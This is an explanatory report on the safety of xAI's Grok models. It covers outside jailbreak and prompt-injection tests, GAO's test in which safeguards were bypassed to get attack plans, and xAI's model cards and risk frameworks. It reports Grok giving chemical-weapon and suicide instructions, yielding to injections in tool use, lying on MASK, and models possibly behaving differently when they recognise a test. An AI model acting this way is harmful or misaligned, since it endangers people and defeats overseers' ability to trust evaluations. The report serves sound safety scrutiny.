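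Holistic AI, which sells AI governance services, sent Grok 4 three sets of 100 prompts through xAI's public API and graded the answers by hand. In *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch*, the company reported unsafe answers to 90% of jailbreaks, 11% of ordinary harmful requests and 15% of overtly malicious ones. This fits the explanation that Grok 4 could refuse many plain requests but not attacks.

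The difference between 11% and 15% is only four answers, too few to support a firm conclusion. Holistic AI did not say what system prompt it used, if any. Its article attributed the antisemitic posts of 8 July to Grok 4, but the @grok account was running an earlier model at the time.

An anonymous researcher reported in a forum post that Grok 4 answered plainly worded requests on 10 and 11 July with instructions related to chemical weapons, drugs and suicide. The researcher mentioned the $30 subscription, which suggests the tests took place in xAI's app. If so, Grok 4 failed even with xAI's own system prompt, a condition SplxAI did not test.

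The researcher did not test malicious code, child safety or advanced help with biological weapons, and warned that xAI's safeguards might have changed since. According to a 15 July update, xAI had added simple keyword filters, but these did not stop the methods in the post. The post gave selected examples and no failure rate, so it can show only that the failures were possible. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* recorded similar reports that security researchers had jailbroken the model within two days of its launch.

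### Have newer versions done better?

The most recent official test does not settle how Grok compares with its rivals. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reported that all four produced feasible plans for attacks. Their safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

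GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), each platform received only one of the two kinds of scenario, a bombing or an act of economic damage. The results therefore show that the safeguards of Grok and its competitors could fail, but they can't be used to rank the four platforms. All the companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests.

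More official results may follow. Rozen and Godoy reported in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that US government scientists have gained access to unreleased xAI models for risk assessments.

Academic tests found that Grok 4.1 Fast had the same difficulty with direct requests that Stanford had found in Grok 4. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with four other models on five standard benchmarks. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest average rate of safe answers, 66.60%, compared with 91.59% for GPT-5.2. On one benchmark of harmful requests, it scored 60.68%, while the other four all scored at least 87%.

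Yet Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second for safety when the same researchers tested models against 30 kinds of jailbreak. It answered safely 46.39% of the time, behind GPT-5.2's 54.26% but ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 41.17%. This contradicts the researchers' summary, which put Grok last or near last on every measure. Grok's safety also varied by language. Under one attack, 97% of its answers were safe in English but only 3% in Chinese.

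In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across all areas and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

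FAR.AI used the same attacks and conditions for all four models, so its test is the clearest evidence that a recent Grok model was easier to break than its strongest rivals. The dollar figures apply only to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI warned that a model could withstand its attacks and still be insecure.

In November, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, published a more favourable result. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 High third for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with 93.31 points, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 were both within 0.3 points of it. xAI may have strengthened its safeguards after Grok 4.5, but a model can also resist most common attacks and still fail against one that an attacker finds after many attempts.

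## What did xAI publish about Grok 4's safety, and what did critics say?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no results from its safety tests until 20 August, 42 days later. In July, critics argued that the company was breaking with the practice of its rivals and had perhaps not tested the model properly at all. xAI's eventual model card answered some of these complaints, but it described Grok 4 with safeguards that the model apparently did not have when SplxAI tested it.

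### What xAI had promised

xAI never made the most direct promise to publish safety reports. Seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As Nolan noted, those commitments included reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

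xAI did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with 15 other companies. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, saying that major AI companies now "agree on basic safety standards". According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook, among other things, to:

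- report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
- publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them.

The commitments are voluntary. They do not mention system cards or set a deadline for reporting on a new model, and they allow companies to withhold some sensitive information. xAI could therefore argue that releasing Grok 4 without a card did not in itself violate them, although saying nothing about the model's risks was hard to reconcile with the promise to report limitations.

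xAI's record on the framework is worse. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it is unclear whether the draft covered Grok 4. xAI also said it would release an updated version within three months. It took more than six.

### The dispute in July

Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* reported criticism from researchers at two of xAI's rivals.

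Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He objected that there was no system card or other information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He added that even DeepSeek R1, which is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak. Grok 4 later scored slightly below DeepSeek R1 on the direct requests in HarmBench in Stanford's tests, which is consistent with his comparison.

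Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He acknowledged problems with OpenAI's and Google's safety reporting, but said that both companies at least assessed their models before release and documented the results, while xAI did not. In another remark, quoted by Nolan, Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. This second criticism was better founded, because Marks had no way of knowing that xAI had not assessed the model.

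Hendrycks replied that it was "false" to say xAI had run no dangerous capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with something like building a biological weapon. He did not give any test results.

The practice that Marks accused xAI of breaking was also less consistent than he implied. Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. xAI eventually published a card for Grok 4 too, but nobody outside the company could have known in July that it would.

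Barak and Marks both worked for competitors of xAI. Barak acknowledged this and wrote that "it's not about competition". Their employment is a good reason to be cautious about words like "reckless" and favourable comparisons with their own employers, but it matters much less for the claim that xAI had published no card, which anyone could check.

Criticism also came from outside the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded companies from A- to F on information sharing and concluded that voluntary pledges were inadequate. According to Nolan, the index found that every major AI company, including xAI, still lacked a robust safety strategy.

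A model card commits a company to specific claims that others can check, and critics began checking xAI's within days. A card might still have told the public little, because a company chooses its own tests and a long list of good scores can reassure people more than it should.

### What the August card reported

xAI reported very low failure rates on most of its tests of misuse:

- **Harmful requests.** xAI collected thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, and used another AI model to judge whether Grok 4 had refused correctly. The answer rate was 0.00, both through the API and in the web app. Adding jailbreaks raised it to 0.01 at most.
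- **AgentHarm.** This benchmark asks a model to carry out malicious tasks with tools, often in several steps. Grok 4's answer rate was 0.14, or about one task in seven, without any jailbreak.
- **AgentDojo.** This tests prompt injection on a model that is using tools, for example by trying to make it send out private data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time.
- **MASK.** This tests honesty with 1,000 questions. The tester asks a question in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie, finds out separately what the model believes, and compares the two answers. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs in 43% of cases.

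In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model about the mammoths without giving it that role. If the model says yes to the tourist but no outside the role, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie.

xAI gave much of the credit for these results to the system prompt. Besides the refusal policy, the prompt contained a warning about jailbreaks, which made the attacks much less successful, and other instructions that reduced dishonesty and political bias. xAI and SplxAI therefore agreed that instructions made a great difference to Grok 4's behaviour.

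But xAI published no refusal figures without the prompt, so the card doesn't address SplxAI's most alarming result. xAI did remove the safeguards to measure what Grok 4 knew about weapons and hacking. In that state, the model scored 60% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts average 22.1%. The model's refusal rate without the prompt would have been useful to know, because xAI named biology as its greatest concern.

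There is a reasonable case for testing a model with its normal safeguards, since these are what customers encounter. However, the card covers the version customers were using in August, so it cannot show how Grok 4 behaved in July.

### When did the safeguards arrive?

xAI's first known change to Grok 4's prompt, in mid-July, was not about harmful requests. Willison (2025) judged that the most relevant addition was the line meant to stop Grok deferring to Musk's views. The instructions against misuse, which xAI later published, apparently followed in late August.

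A critic reported in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that Grok 4 did not match its card. When the critic tried the model about a week after the card's date, it still complied with a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. By the following week it refused, and some quick tests suggested that xAI had begun filtering certain words.

The critic was unsure how to reconcile this with an answer rate of zero. xAI's test requests may have stated their criminal purpose openly, which would make them easier to refuse than a bare technical question. Stanford's HarmBench score of 0.40 for Grok 4 supports this explanation. But it would not fully explain the discrepancy, because xAI had also written that it used filters against chemical weapons on all its products. The filters may have missed the request, or xAI may not have finished installing the safeguards when it dated the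 card.

The rate of zero also applied only to English. The card described requests in six languages, but xAI admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that a settings error had restricted its earlier tests to the English ones. xAI deserves credit for correcting this publicly, but for almost three months the card claimed broader protection than xAI had measured.

The critic reported that xAI made another change to the card on 21 or 22 August, without announcing it or updating the card's date. xAI removed a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to that paragraph, the institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models, and that it fell short of human professionals at hacking. xAI kept the claim that "third-party testing" had shown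 the limits of Grok 4's hacking ability, but the revised card no longer identified the tester.

### Two numerical limits

On the same day as the card, xAI (2025) published the finished version of its Risk Management Framework, which set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions.

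The critic thought the honesty limit was close to useless. MASK measures whether a model will lie when it's given a reason to, such as a job in marketing. It can't detect the more serious worry about losing control of AI, which is that a model might pursue its own goals while behaving well whenever it suspects a test. xAI partly conceded this when it wrote in the framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

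The limit was generous even as a measure of ordinary honesty. A model that does not lie may still not be honest, because it may dodge the question or have no consistent belief. The critic cited Grok 2, which lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

xAI soon exceeded the limit anyway. In its card for Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model it announced the following week, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. It argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was for programming, was unlikely to see wide use as a general assistant, and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. These may be sensible reasons to accept the risk. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI did not acknowledge that it had missed its own target.

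The limit on biology and chemistry relates more closely to a real danger, but xAI did not specify whether it applied to jailbreaks. xAI also gave no result for these questions in the Grok 4 card, so readers could not tell whether the model had passed. The critic added that a low average offers little reassurance if an attacker can find one jailbreak that works every time. FAR.AI's later test of Grok 4.5 supports this concern.

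Other parts of the framework were more useful. xAI promised to let employees report breaches anonymously, and said it might publish the share of its code written by AI. The critic, who called the framework as a whole "profoundly unserious", thought tracking this kind of internal use was better than nothing.

### Later model cards

xAI dated its Grok 4.1 card 17 November 2025 and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) 7 April 2026. Both models were already open to the public when xAI wrote the cards. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

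| Test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.20 (single agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AgentHarm | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AgentDojo | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| MASK | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Grok 4.1's rate of 0.07 does not prove that it was worse than Grok 4 at refusing harmful requests, because xAI was now testing in all six languages. Grok 4.1's MASK result was just under the limit of 0.50.

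The Grok 4.1 card also gave the first figures for xAI's input filter. The filter missed 3% of the biology questions when they were asked plainly and 20% when they included a prompt injection. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The model itself would still have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so the overall failure rate was probably lower. But if xAI meant its 1-in-20 limit to cover attacks, the filter alone did not meet it.

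Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4 on both tests that involve tools. In AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. In AgentHarm, the model complied with 30% of malicious tasks, up from 14%. xAI did not explain either increase. Its Grok 4.20 card compared the two models on honesty, overconfidence and knowledge of weapons, but omitted Grok 4's AgentHarm and AgentDojo results, so readers had to open the old card to notice the change.

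The results may not be directly comparable. xAI tested Grok 4 with a protective system prompt and Grok 4.1 with its normal one, but did not specify which prompt, if any, it used for Grok 4.20 on these two tests. If it used none, the new figures would be better evidence of the effects of the model's training and weaker evidence of a decline. Either way, a one-in-three attack success rate is a serious weakness for a model that reads emails or web pages on someone's behalf. The improvement on MASK also calls for some caution, because xAI had modified the test.

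In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also described an automated audit in which an AI model invented scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. In ordinary chats, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse slightly less often than Grok 4, at 14% compared with 19%. With system prompts that encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI called this a side effect of the model's improved ability to follow the system prompt. This is good evidence that obedience to the system prompt can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the prompt, as SplxAI's scores for Grok 4 had suggested.

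xAI reported no outside testing in the Grok 4.1 card. For Grok 4.20, it gave outside evaluators an early version and asked them to test refusals and look for deception and scheming. It did not name them or publish what they found, which was less than it had disclosed in the original Grok 4 card.

In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also reported no tests of the images the model could generate through a tool called Grok Imagine. Grok had drawn criticism earlier in 2026 for making sexualised images.

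### From voluntary promises to legal terms

xAI's later frameworks borrowed more of their language from the law. In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It also adopted the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. In August, xAI had focused on attacks that might cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's definition starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, with the same sum for damage. It covers a model that escapes its developer's control or commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, as well as one that gives a person expert-level help with a weapon. xAI kept both of its numerical limits.

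xAI (2026) dropped the limits from the next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026. That version follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and sorts risks into four groups: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI committed to doing a full risk assessment at least once a year, evaluating models before wider release, and reporting incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

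xAI also took cyberattacks more seriously. In December it had relied on its basic refusal policy, on the grounds that its models were weaker than a human professional. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences.

In most respects the new framework is more thorough than the one from August 2025, and few critics will object to the removal of the MASK limit. But xAI replaced the numerical limits with a promise to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", based on an overall judgment of the evidence. The framework mentions risk tiers but doesn't give the point where each begins. The Seoul commitments include the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Outsiders could do that for Grok Code Fast 1 by comparing its MASK result of 71.9% with the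 50% limit, but xAI has published no limit they can use for models released under the new framework.
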